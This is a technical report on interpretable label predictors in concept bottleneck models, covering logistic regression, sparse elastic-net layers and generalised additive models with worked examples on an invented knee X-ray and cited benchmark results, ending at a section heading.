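# Interpretable label predictors in concept bottleneck models: logistic regression, additive models and decision trees

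## What does the second stage of a concept bottleneck model do, and why make it interpretable?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine learning model that predicts in two steps. From an input such as an X-ray or a photograph, it first predicts a set of concepts named in advance, such as "the joint space is narrow" or "the wing is black". It then uses only those concepts to predict the label, such as the severity of arthritis or the species of a bird. The first step is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights how it reaches its predictions. The second step starts from a list of named values, so it can use a much simpler model, perhaps one that a person can follow. This report covers logistic regression, which adds up weighted concepts; generalised additive models, which add up one curve per concept; and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests.

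Before the approach had this name, researchers in 2009 were already recognising faces and identifying animals by first predicting intermediate attributes. Neural networks trained directly from input to label soon became more accurate than these systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with a simple method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept. Only the training examples need concept annotations.

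### From input to concepts to label

Write x for the input, c for the list of k concept values and y for the label. The concept predictor g maps x to a score for each concept, the label predictor f maps those scores to a label, and the whole model computes y = f(g(x)). The bottleneck consists in the fact that f has no other access to x. Whatever g fails to pass on is lost to the prediction. (The letters vary between papers. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use f and g the other way round.)

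The scores can be logits, probabilities or binary values. For a yes-or-no concept, the network typically produces a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the concept is present. The sigmoid function 1/(1+e^−logit) converts the logit back to p. A model uses soft concepts if it passes the probabilities or logits to f, and hard concepts if it first converts each probability to 0 or 1, normally with a cutoff of one half. When concepts are mutually exclusive, the hard version sets the highest-scoring one to 1 and the rest to 0.

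All the sections use the same invented example. The label is "severe arthritis", there are three concepts, and g has produced the probabilities below for one patient's knee.

| Concept | Probability | Logit | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of the joint space | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Bone spur | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |

Converting the values to 0 or 1 erases the difference between a near-certain narrowing and a doubtful calcification. Logits widen that difference, putting narrowing more than five times as far from zero as calcification. The same formula for f therefore gives different answers depending on which column it receives. In their classification models, Koh and colleagues fed f the logits, except when they trained it on true concept values. Using probabilities instead raised a jointly trained bird classifier's error from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they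 suspected that the sigmoid's flattening effect had made training harder.

### Three ways to train the two stages

We train the model by choosing f and g to make a loss L small, where L grows as a prediction departs from the true value. L is squared error when predicting a number and cross-entropy when predicting a category. We index training examples by i and concepts by j. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

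| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σᵢ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) | Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) |
| Sequential | The same; g then stays fixed | Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) |
| Joint | Σᵢ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)] | The same loss, minimised over f and g together |

In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept penalty vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, while very large values make joint training approach sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee task and λ = 0.01 for the bird task.

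The training scheme affects how f should be interpreted. Under independent training, f is trained only on the true annotations, so it describes how the annotated concepts relate to the label. The drawback is that f is trained on clean zeros and ones but in use may receive scores such as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Hard concepts remove part of this mismatch, but not the part caused by wrong concept predictions. Under sequential training, f adapts to the errors of g. If g detects spurs badly, the spur score will tend to carry less weight in f than real spurs warrant, and a reader who took that weight for medical knowledge would be misled.

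Joint training also lets the concept scores shift to suit the label. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that joint training often gives the best classification but risks letting concepts drift from their intended meaning. This drift is one source of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean.

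Joint training normally relies on gradients, and an ordinary decision tree provides no useful gradient because its output jumps from one value to another. In the joint variant of their method, Ragkousis and Parbhoo therefore trained g together with a linear layer, then fitted trees to the resulting scores.

### What a readable label predictor adds

The bottleneck names the evidence. It does not show how f weighs that evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees the three hard values for the invented knee (narrowing, no spur, calcification) and the verdict "severe". At least three rules would produce it:

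- severe if the joint space is narrow;
- severe if there is narrowing and calcification;
- severe if any two of the three findings are present.

The three rules agree on this patient. If the calcification turns out to be an image artefact, only the narrowing rule still gives "severe". If the patient has a spur instead of the calcification, the any-two rule still gives "severe", but the rule that requires calcification does not. The radiologist cannot tell from a list of detected concepts which rule the model uses. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a user can understand how the concepts contribute to a prediction, provided that f is interpretable.

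Even an opaque f can be partly explained when its inputs have names, because anyone can change a concept value and watch the output. Koh and colleagues explained their models' predictions this way, for example by saying that a model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not classified the joint space as too narrow. With three hard yes-or-no concepts, there are only eight possible inputs, so a table of eight rows describes any f completely. But ten concepts with four levels each have about a million combinations, and 112 yes-or-no concepts have about 5 × 10³³. At that size, probing f shows its behavior only in the cases somebody tries, while a readable f also shows how it treats the others.

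A readable f also helps to diagnose errors. When a prediction is wrong, either g has predicted a concept incorrectly or f has mapped correct concepts to the wrong label. Anyone who knows the true concepts can find out which by feeding them to f. If the error is in f, reading it helps to show what is wrong and whether other patients will be affected.

Interpretable label predictors may, however, be less expressive. Zhang and colleagues point out that logistic regression may fail to capture interactions between concepts, where the effect of one concept depends on another. How much accuracy is lost as a result depends heavily on the task.

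### Transparency, fidelity and faithfulness

"Interpretable" covers at least three different properties, and a label predictor can have one without another.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can read f and work out its output by hand. For the ten concepts in Koh and colleagues' knee data, a linear f needs ten weights and an intercept, and a patient reader can do the sum. The network they used has two layers of 50 units before its output and roughly 3,150 parameters, too many to work through by hand. Transparency depends on size as well as form. A linear layer from 112 bird attributes to 200 species has 22,400 weights, more than the knee network, although each species' score is readable on its own.

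Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what f computes. It becomes an issue when the explanation is separate from f. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested the Entropy-Net, a neural label predictor that comes with a procedure for extracting logical formulas from it. The formulas' fidelity to the network's predictions was 47% on bird photographs with only 45 of the usual 112 concepts, 56% on intensive-care records and 78% on handwritten digits. A decision tree scored 100% throughout because the tree is its own explanation. The low figures were measured with incomplete concept sets. Ragkousis and Parbhoo note that the Entropy-Net's designers had reported nearly perfect fidelity in most of their own experiments.

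An explanation in terms of concepts is faithful to the degree that it gives the real reasons for the whole model's prediction, from the image onwards. Suppose a hospital sends its worst cases to one X-ray machine that leaves a small mark on the film, and g raises the narrowing score whenever the mark is there. A decision tree that predicts "severe" from a high narrowing score is fully transparent and has perfect fidelity to f, but its explanation is unfaithful because the prediction is really based on the mark.

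The literature does not consistently distinguish between these terms. Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe their method's predictions as faithful "in terms of fidelity", which is a claim about the second stage only. Logistic regression, additive models and trees provide fidelity, and they are also transparent if they are small enough. They cannot guarantee faithfulness on their own, because it also depends on g.

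### The birds and the knees

Much of the evidence on label predictors comes from two datasets that Koh and colleagues prepared, and how they prepared the data affects what f can learn.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, or about 59 per species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph. Their marks are noisy. For example, one worker marked a belly as red where another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the marks by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) traces these to 28 underlying attributes, such as wing colour, each split into one yes-or-no concept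 per value.

After the vote, all training photographs of a species have the same concept values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) call such concepts class-level in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. An independently trained f therefore receives at most 200 different concept lists, one for each species, so its task is close to looking up a row in a table. The vote also overrides real differences within a species, such as those between males and females or young and adult birds, and it marks parts as present that the photograph does not show. Readers can learn from an interpretable f fitted to these data which attributes separate the species, but not how variation within a species relates to the label, because the annotations contain no such variation.

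The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each observation being one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard 0-to-4 severity score assigned by radiologists. The concepts are clinical findings that radiologists also use to assign the grade. They are recorded for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Predicting the label from the concepts is therefore more like a real judgement than it is in the bird data, where it is a lookup.

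Except for joint space narrowing, the study recorded the detailed findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for "spur" can thus mean that a radiologist found none, or that nobody checked because the patient's knees were fairly healthy. Zeros of the second kind can help any f fitted to these values predict the grade, which anyone interpreting f should know. The zeros also made grades 0 and 1 nearly impossible to tell apart using the findings, so Koh and colleagues merged them and used a scale from 0 to 3.

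The researchers dropped eight of the 18 recorded findings that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) in different parts of the knee. The paper's main text mentions calcification among the concepts, but the eight dropped findings include chondrocalcinosis, which is calcium deposits in cartilage. The invented example keeps calcification as a third finding for convenience, so it does not reproduce the real concept set.

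### What researchers use in practice

Koh and colleagues did not always use an interpretable second stage. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, which is logistic regression extended to 200 classes. For the knees, it was the small three-layer network, which predicted the grade as a number. They also tried a linear layer on the knees. Its label accuracy was similar, but correcting the concepts by hand improved its predictions less than the network's.

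Linear layers have dominated since then. Knab and colleagues classify 108 works by label predictor but give no shares, so the figures below come from counting the rows of their table.

| Label predictor | Works |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | 70 |
| Multi-layer neural network | 16 |
| Linear layer and multi-layer network | 1 |
| Symbolic rules or programs | 6 |
| Graph neural network | 3 |
| Large language model | 3 |
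| Miscellaneous | 9 |

Just under two thirds of the label predictors in the survey's table are linear. This slightly overstates the linear share, because the table lists Koh and colleagues as linear only and leaves out the network they used for knee X-rays. The survey calls multi-layer networks a common fallback where a task needs more expressive power. They remain in use, accounting for 6 of the 54 works dated up to 2024 and 10 of the 54 dated 2025 or 2026.

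"Linear" also covers methods other than logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues give each label a template of zeros and ones and choose the label whose template is closest to the concept probabilities. They argue that people recognise things by which traits are present, and that weights are a less natural explanation. If the template for "severe arthritis" were narrowing 1, spur 0, calcification 1, the invented knee's probabilities would differ from it by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, giving a distance of 0.8. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, this distance is a weighted sum of the probabilities plus a constant, with each weight either plus or minus one. The survey therefore classifies the method as linear.

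The table has no category for decision trees or generalised additive models. Ragkousis and Parbhoo list both, along with logistic regression, as label predictors that fit the original definition, but their own study of trees is not among the 108 works.

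## What does logistic regression on concepts show, and what does it hide?

The second stage is usually a linear layer, and most of these layers are logistic regressions. Logistic regression multiplies each concept's value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a probability. Anyone who has the weights and the concept values can redo the sum. Working out what a single weight means is harder, and with many concepts and labels there are too many sums for anyone to check.

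### The formula and a worked case

For a yes-or-no label, the formula is

logit(p) = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here p is the probability of the label, cⱼ is the value of concept j and wⱼ is its weight. The intercept b, often called the bias, is the logit when every concept value is zero. Applying the sigmoid function to the logit gives p.

Suppose the label predictor for the invented knee takes probabilities as inputs and has an intercept of −3 and weights of 3, 2 and 1.

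| Term | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of the joint space | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Bone spur | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Calcification | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Intercept | | | −3.0 |
| Total (logit) | | | 0.9 |

The probability of severe arthritis is 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or about 0.71. Narrowing supplies most of the evidence. The spur has twice the weight of the calcification, but they contribute equally because g assigned the spur half the probability it assigned the calcification. Contributions therefore vary between patients, even though the weights in f stay the same.

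The radiologist can work out the model's rule from the weights, but not from a list of detected concepts. With hard values, narrowing plus either of the other findings gives a positive logit, so the model predicts "severe". A spur alone gives −1 and calcification alone gives −2, so neither is enough for that prediction. Narrowing alone gives exactly 0, a probability of one half, and so does a spur with calcification.

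### A weight is a change in log-odds

Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, raising a concept's value by 1, with the other values unchanged, adds the concept's weight w to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^w. In the invented model, narrowing multiplies the odds of severe arthritis by about 20, a spur by 7.4 and calcification by 2.7.

Those factors are the same for every patient, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability. Calcification raises the probability from 5% to 12% for a patient with no other finding, and from 50% to 73% for a patient with narrowing. "Calcification adds 23 percentage points" is therefore not true of every patient.

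Logistic regression gives each concept a fixed weight, so one concept's effect on the log-odds cannot depend on another concept. For example, it cannot represent a label that applies only when exactly one of two findings is present (XOR). If the real relationship contains an interaction, training still produces one weight per concept, and readers cannot tell from the weights that the interaction is missing.

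### With several labels, only differences count

For more than two labels, each label m has its own intercept and its own row of weights, which give it a score sₘ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

sₘ = bₘ + Σⱼ wₘⱼcⱼ

pₘ = e^sₘ / Σᵣ e^sᵣ

Dividing the probabilities of two labels a and b cancels the denominator:

log(pₐ/p_b) = (bₐ − b_b) + Σⱼ (wₐⱼ − w_bⱼ)cⱼ

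Only the differences between the classes' weights affect the predictions. Suppose the knee labels were "none", "moderate" and "severe", and narrowing had weights of 0, 2 and 3 for them. The weight for "moderate" is positive, but narrowing makes "moderate" less likely relative to "severe". Adding 10 to all three weights would change no prediction. Narrowing also lowers the probability of "none", despite its weight of zero, because it raises the other two scores.

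To explain why a photograph was classified as a crow and not a raven, a reader has to subtract the raven's row of weights from the crow's. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 22,400 weights in 200 rows, one per species, which gives 19,900 pairs of species to compare. A chart of the largest weights for "crow" omits concepts that matter because they favour another species.

### What a weight means depends on the scale

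If the invented model received logits instead of probabilities, the same weights would give a total of 2.30 and a probability of 0.91. Researchers would refit the weights to the new inputs, but the refitted weights would mean something else. When the inputs are probabilities, a weight is the change in the total as a concept goes from certainly absent to certainly present. With logits, it is the change when the concept's odds are multiplied by e, and there is no upper limit to what one concept can contribute. Therefore, if a concept has a larger weight in a model fitted to zeros and ones than in a model fitted to logits, this does not show that the first model relies on it more heavily.

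Many later models first standardise the scores by subtracting each concept's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the score. For a yes-or-no concept with a standardised weight of 1, presence raises the log-odds by 2 compared with absence if the concept appears in half the images, and by 4.6 if it appears in 5% of them.

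The scale also determines how an absent concept affects the prediction. With probabilities, the invented spur adds 0.6 towards "severe" even though g predicts that it is probably absent. With logits, it contributes 2 × (−0.85) = −1.7, which counts against "severe". A negative score for a concept with a negative weight counts in favour of the label.

Models vary greatly in how often their explanations rely on negative concept scores. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) examined the five largest contributions to each prediction on the CUB bird dataset. Negative scores accounted for 0.56% of these contributions in its own model and 23.1% in an earlier model from *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023), whose explanations included "NOT a brown and white color scheme". A missing feature can be legitimate evidence, and birdwatchers do use it to rule species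 out, but it usually narrows things down very little because most concepts are absent from most photographs. "NOT" is also too strong, since a negative standardised score only means that the score is below the training average.

Some of this depends on how the concepts are worded. If the invented model replaced narrowing with "normal joint space", whose value is 1 minus the value for narrowing, the weight would be −3 and the intercept would become 0. Every prediction would stay the same, but the evidence would now come from the absence of normal joint space rather than the presence of narrowing.

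### Correlated concepts and causes

Suppose we add sclerosis, the hardening of bone, to the invented concepts, and it appears in the training data exactly when narrowing does. Weights for narrowing and sclerosis of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2 would then fit equally well, because each pair adds up to 3 whenever the two findings occur together. A doctor who saw the weight of −2 might conclude that sclerosis protects the knee. The pairs give different results only for patients who have one finding without the other. For example, sclerosis alone would contribute 0, 1.5 or −2. Real concepts seldom coincide perfectly, but when they nearly do, a few unusual training cases can determine how the weight is split between them, and even whether one of the weights is negative.

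A weight describes how the prediction changes when one concept changes and the others stay fixed, and the training data may contain few cases where that happened. It is not a causal effect in the world. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) warn in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that their weights may not reflect causal effects, which they say would require accounting for interactions between concepts. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value could improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

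### How a sparse layer is fitted

One way to shorten the sum is to force most weights to be exactly zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, developed the fitting program that many concept bottleneck models now use. It minimises the elastic-net objective, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the usual loss:

(average prediction loss) + λ [ (1−α)/2 · Σⱼ wⱼ² + α · Σⱼ |wⱼ| ]

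The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, splits it between the two parts. The absolute-value part produces the zeros because, after each step that improves the fit, the program moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.5, a weight of 1.2 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. The squared part only divides weights by a constant, so it shrinks them without making them zero.

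The squared part of the penalty matters when concepts are correlated. In the example of narrowing and sclerosis, the absolute values of the weights add up to 3 for both (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), but to 7 for (5, −2). Penalising them therefore rules out the misleading minus sign but doesn't separate the first two pairs. The squares add up to 9 for (3, 0) and 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so the squared part favours an even split. This makes the weights easier to read but doesn't show which of the two findings matters.

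Wong and colleagues fit a whole series of models, called a regularisation path:

1. Standardise the inputs, so that the penalty treats them alike.
2. Find the smallest λ at which every weight is zero.
3. Lower λ in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, to a thousandth of its starting value. Each fit starts from the previous solution, and more inputs acquire weights as λ falls.
4. Choose one model from the path by its accuracy on held-out data, its number of nonzero weights, or both.

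The order in which inputs enter the model roughly ranks their usefulness, and strongly correlated inputs tend to enter together because of the squared part of the penalty. Slow fitting was previously the obstacle. On 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, the standard program took almost 13 hours and the new one took 33 minutes.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to the unnamed features in the last layers of ordinary networks, not to concepts. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, an accurate model needed only about 20 features per category, while the usual dense layer used 2,048. In the version they studied in detail, accuracy fell from 74.0% with the dense layer to 72.2% with the sparse one. When they kept only the ten largest weights for each category, the sparse layer still reached 69.8% but the dense layer dropped to 58.5%, which shows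 that the largest weights of a dense layer are a poor summary of it.

They also tested whether people could predict the model's scoring. Participants saw pictures representing five features of a hidden category, along with the features' weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that category. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

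### Sparse layers over named concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the elastic net to concept bottlenecks. Their post-hoc CBM starts from a trained network. For each concept, they collect 50 images that contain it and 50 that do not, and fit a linear boundary separating the two groups in the network's feature space. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and an image's concept score is how far its features extend in that direction. A sparse linear layer then maps these scores to labels.

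The skin lesion model used eight clinical concepts. The three largest weights towards "malignant" were on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which agrees with what dermatologists look for. On one set of skin images, the model scored 0.947 on a measure of how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.963 for the original network. The paper also describes the two as matching on a second set, but there the model scored 0.736 and the original network 0.821.

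Eight concepts were few enough to read easily, but on other tasks the available concepts didn't capture enough to predict the label well. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, a model with 170 concepts reached 52% accuracy, compared with 70% for the original network. For such cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds a second linear predictor running directly from the network's features to the label, which raised accuracy to 68%. The hybrid keeps the plain model's concept weights, so a chart of them looks the same, but it omits the part of the prediction that now comes from the network's unnamed features.

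The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues needs no concept annotations. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for each label, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, provides the training signal for g. The concept lists are long, with 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet, so Oikarinen and colleagues fitted f with the elastic net. They set α to 0.99 and adjusted λ until each label had between 25 and 35 nonzero weights, which they judged few enough to keep decisions interpretable. Accuracy was 74.3% on CUB, against 76.7% for the ordinary network, and 72.0% on ImageNet, against 76.1%.

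### Accuracy against the number of concepts

Thirty terms per label is still a long explanation, and papers that use different numbers of concepts are hard to compare. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per label:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in f) / (number of labels)

"VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" reports accuracy at a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, chosen so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision, and average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a chosen NEC, the paper takes the nearest model on the regularisation path and removes its smallest weights until the count is exact. Its own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check which proposed concepts are visible in each training image. The paper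 also tests a concept layer with random, untrained weights for comparison.

| Concept scores | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| Random | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Limiting each label to five concepts barely reduced VLG-CBM's accuracy but greatly reduced the label-free model's. The label-free model's good accuracy at about 30 weights per label therefore depended on many small contributions that a short explanation would leave out.

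The random row suggests that a small NEC does not always limit leakage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it does, because the accuracy of random concepts falls quickly as NEC shrinks. This happened on ImageNet, but on CUB five random scores per species still reached 68.9%, well above the label-free model. The underlying network had already been trained to recognise these birds, and random mixtures of its features probably still separate the species. With CLIP as the underlying network, random scores reached only 25.4%. A short sum can thus be accurate even if its terms mean nothing. Longer sums have the same problem, because a linear concept predictor with enough outputs can pass on all of a network's features, whatever its concepts are called.

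They also tested the common practice of listing only the top five concepts. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each species and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49% for the label-free model, 81% and 98% for two other models, and 0.12% for VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM already averaged five weights per species, so the deletion removed little, and the test is more informative about the other models. For those, a top-five list leaves out enough of the sum to change about half of the predictions or more.

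NEC is an average, so it can hide the fact that some labels have many more terms than others. It also counts weights, whereas a single decision depends on weights multiplied by concept values. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extend NEC to single decisions with the number of contributing concepts. They point out that the model is in effect a black box when the leading concepts together contribute much less than the rest combined.

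### Choosing fewer concepts

Research in 2026 has turned to selecting a small set of concepts in the first place. Simply discarding the weaker scores works badly. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-100 in which keeping only the highest concept scores of a label-free model, at a budget of five, cut its accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%. The concepts with the highest scores are not necessarily the ones that distinguish the labels. (Srivastava and colleagues had measured 56.5% for a label-free model on the same dataset at an NEC of 5, so such figures are best compared within one paper.)

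*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead orders the concepts and groups them into nested sets of increasing size, so a user can choose how many concepts to use.

The most recent proposal, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, builds the list one concept at a time. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's features as a large pool of patterns, few of which are active at once. An opaque "teacher" network trained on the same features provides the standard to match. Each round has four steps:

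1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and find the images with the largest remaining error.
2. Locate the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Among the patterns active there, add the one that best accounts for the remaining error.
4. Retrain the linear predictor, and stop once it comes close enough to the teacher or no longer improves.

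A final round of training repeatedly cuts the ordered list at a random point, so the predictor works with any number of concepts from the top. The patterns are named last, when there are few enough for a person to check.

Averaged over six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Selecting concepts at random took 231 and fell 2.1 points short. On a set of news articles, 94 concepts matched the 90.4% accuracy of a linear model that used 31,477. Harder tasks required more concepts. On three image tasks with 10 or 20 labels, at most 27 concepts were enough to reach 90% of the final accuracy, but classifying seven types of skin lesion took 135.

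These totals are not comparable with an NEC of 5, because they count the whole list rather than the terms for each label. If all 27 concepts have a weight for each of ten labels, there are 270 weights to read. AnyBottle can also stop early on easy images. It used two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence and 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95%. An explanation with two terms is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether concepts further down the list would have changed the answer. Stammer and colleagues add that concepts are selected for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the short list will reproduce it.

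### When can someone check the layer by hand?

The models above differ enormously in how much there is to read.

| Model | Weights per label | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, malignant or benign | At most 8 | At most 8 |
| VLG-CBM, CUB, NEC 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 25–35 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Dense layer, CUB | 112 | 22,400 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 25–35 | 25,000–35,000 |

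(The first row counts the differences between the two labels' weights, and intercepts are left out throughout.)

Checking one prediction takes much less work than checking the whole model. To see why a photograph was classified as a crow rather than a raven, a reader needs two rows of weights, which together contain about 10 terms at an NEC of 5, about 60 in the label-free model and 224 in the dense layer. Ten products are easy to work through and 60 are tedious but possible, but few people would add up 224 for a single bird. Approving a model before anyone uses it requires reading every row. A dermatologist can do that for eight weights, and an ornithologist could get through 1,000 by taking one species at a time. With 25,000 weights, the layer is transparent only in the sense that every number is available.

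No experiment has established how many terms people will add up when reading an explanation. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, cite earlier research in which users preferred a handful of concepts per explanation. In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, participants rated five-concept explanations from VLG-CBM only slightly above those from the label-free model, at 3.33 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference. Five is a sensible convention, and about ten terms per comparison seems a reasonable maximum, provided those terms are the entire sum and not just its largest part.

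Even then, a correct sum can include concepts that are not present in the image. Panousis and Marcos found that models often reach high accuracy by using such concepts, and that sparsity does not prevent this. They therefore also measure precision, the share of a prediction's active concepts that human annotators marked as present. If two of the five concepts behind "crow" are not in the photograph, a reader can verify the sum and still get a false description of the bird.

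## When does a generalised additive model say more than logistic regression?

Logistic regression gives each concept a single weight, so raising a concept's score from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the logit as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the weight with a curve. The model still adds up one contribution per concept, so a reader can redo the sum, but a contribution can rise steeply in one range and stay flat in another. If every concept is either 0 or 1, the curves give a reader no more information than the weights would.

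### One curve per concept

The formula is

link(E[y]) = b + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₖ(cₖ)

E[y] is the average value of y that the model predicts, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability p. The link function converts this prediction to a scale on which contributions add up. It is the logit for a yes-or-no label, and for a numerical label it can leave the prediction unchanged. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that maps the value of concept j to its contribution. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, fⱼ(cⱼ) = wⱼcⱼ.

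Suppose an additive model for the invented knee has the same intercept as the logistic regression, −3, and its three curves give 2.8, 0.1 and 0.5 for this patient.

| Term | Probability | Logistic regression | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of the joint space | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Bone spur | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Calcification | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Intercept | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total (logit) | | 0.9 | 0.4 |
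| Probability of severe arthritis | | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the spur. Here are more values of its invented curve, next to the straight line of the logistic regression:

| Spur score | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (weight 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Curve | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The curve has a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. If this patient's spur score rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of severe arthritis would go only from 0.60 to 0.65, but at 0.7 it would be 0.89. A plot of the three curves, together with the intercept, describes f completely and exactly, so fidelity is perfect, as it is for logistic regression.

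An additive model can also include pairwise terms, which give each pair of concepts its own surface:

link(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(cⱼ) + Σ fⱼₘ(cⱼ, cₘ)

The second sum runs over all or selected pairs of concepts. Papers often abbreviate this version to GA²M. Readers usually view a pairwise term as a heat map, with one concept on each axis and colour showing the term's contribution.

### On a yes-or-no concept, every curve is a straight line

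If a concept is always 0 or 1, the model only ever uses two points of its curve, f(0) and f(1). A straight line passes through any two points, so for these values

f(c) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))c

Putting this into the formula for the whole model gives

b + Σ fⱼ(cⱼ) = [b + Σ fⱼ(0)] + Σ [fⱼ(1) − fⱼ(0)]cⱼ

The right-hand side is a logistic regression. The first bracket is its intercept, and each concept's weight is f(1) − f(0), whatever shape the curves take between 0 and 1. In the invented example, the curves start at 0 and end at 3, 2 and 1, so those are the weights. With the hard values 1, 0 and 1, both models give a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73.

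An additive model fitted to the 112 yes-or-no attributes of the CUB birds is therefore equivalent to logistic regression, but takes more work to fit. Adding pairwise terms changes this, because the surface for two yes-or-no concepts has four values. The intercept and the two single-concept weights account for three of them, and the fourth acts as a weight on the product cⱼcₘ, which lets the model represent XOR.

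A curve can represent more than a single weight when a concept has more than two values. If a radiologist grades spurs from 0 to 3, a single weight gives every step up the scale the same effect, while a curve lets the effect differ between steps. Logistic regression can do the same if someone recodes the grade as several yes-or-no inputs, one per level. Curves can also represent more when f receives soft concepts.

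A meaningful curve over soft concepts requires sequential or joint training. Independent training fits f to the annotations, and if these are all zeros and ones, the data do not constrain the curve between those values. The fitting method alone determines that part of the curve, so a threshold at 0.6 would be an artefact.

### What a threshold or a dip in the curve means

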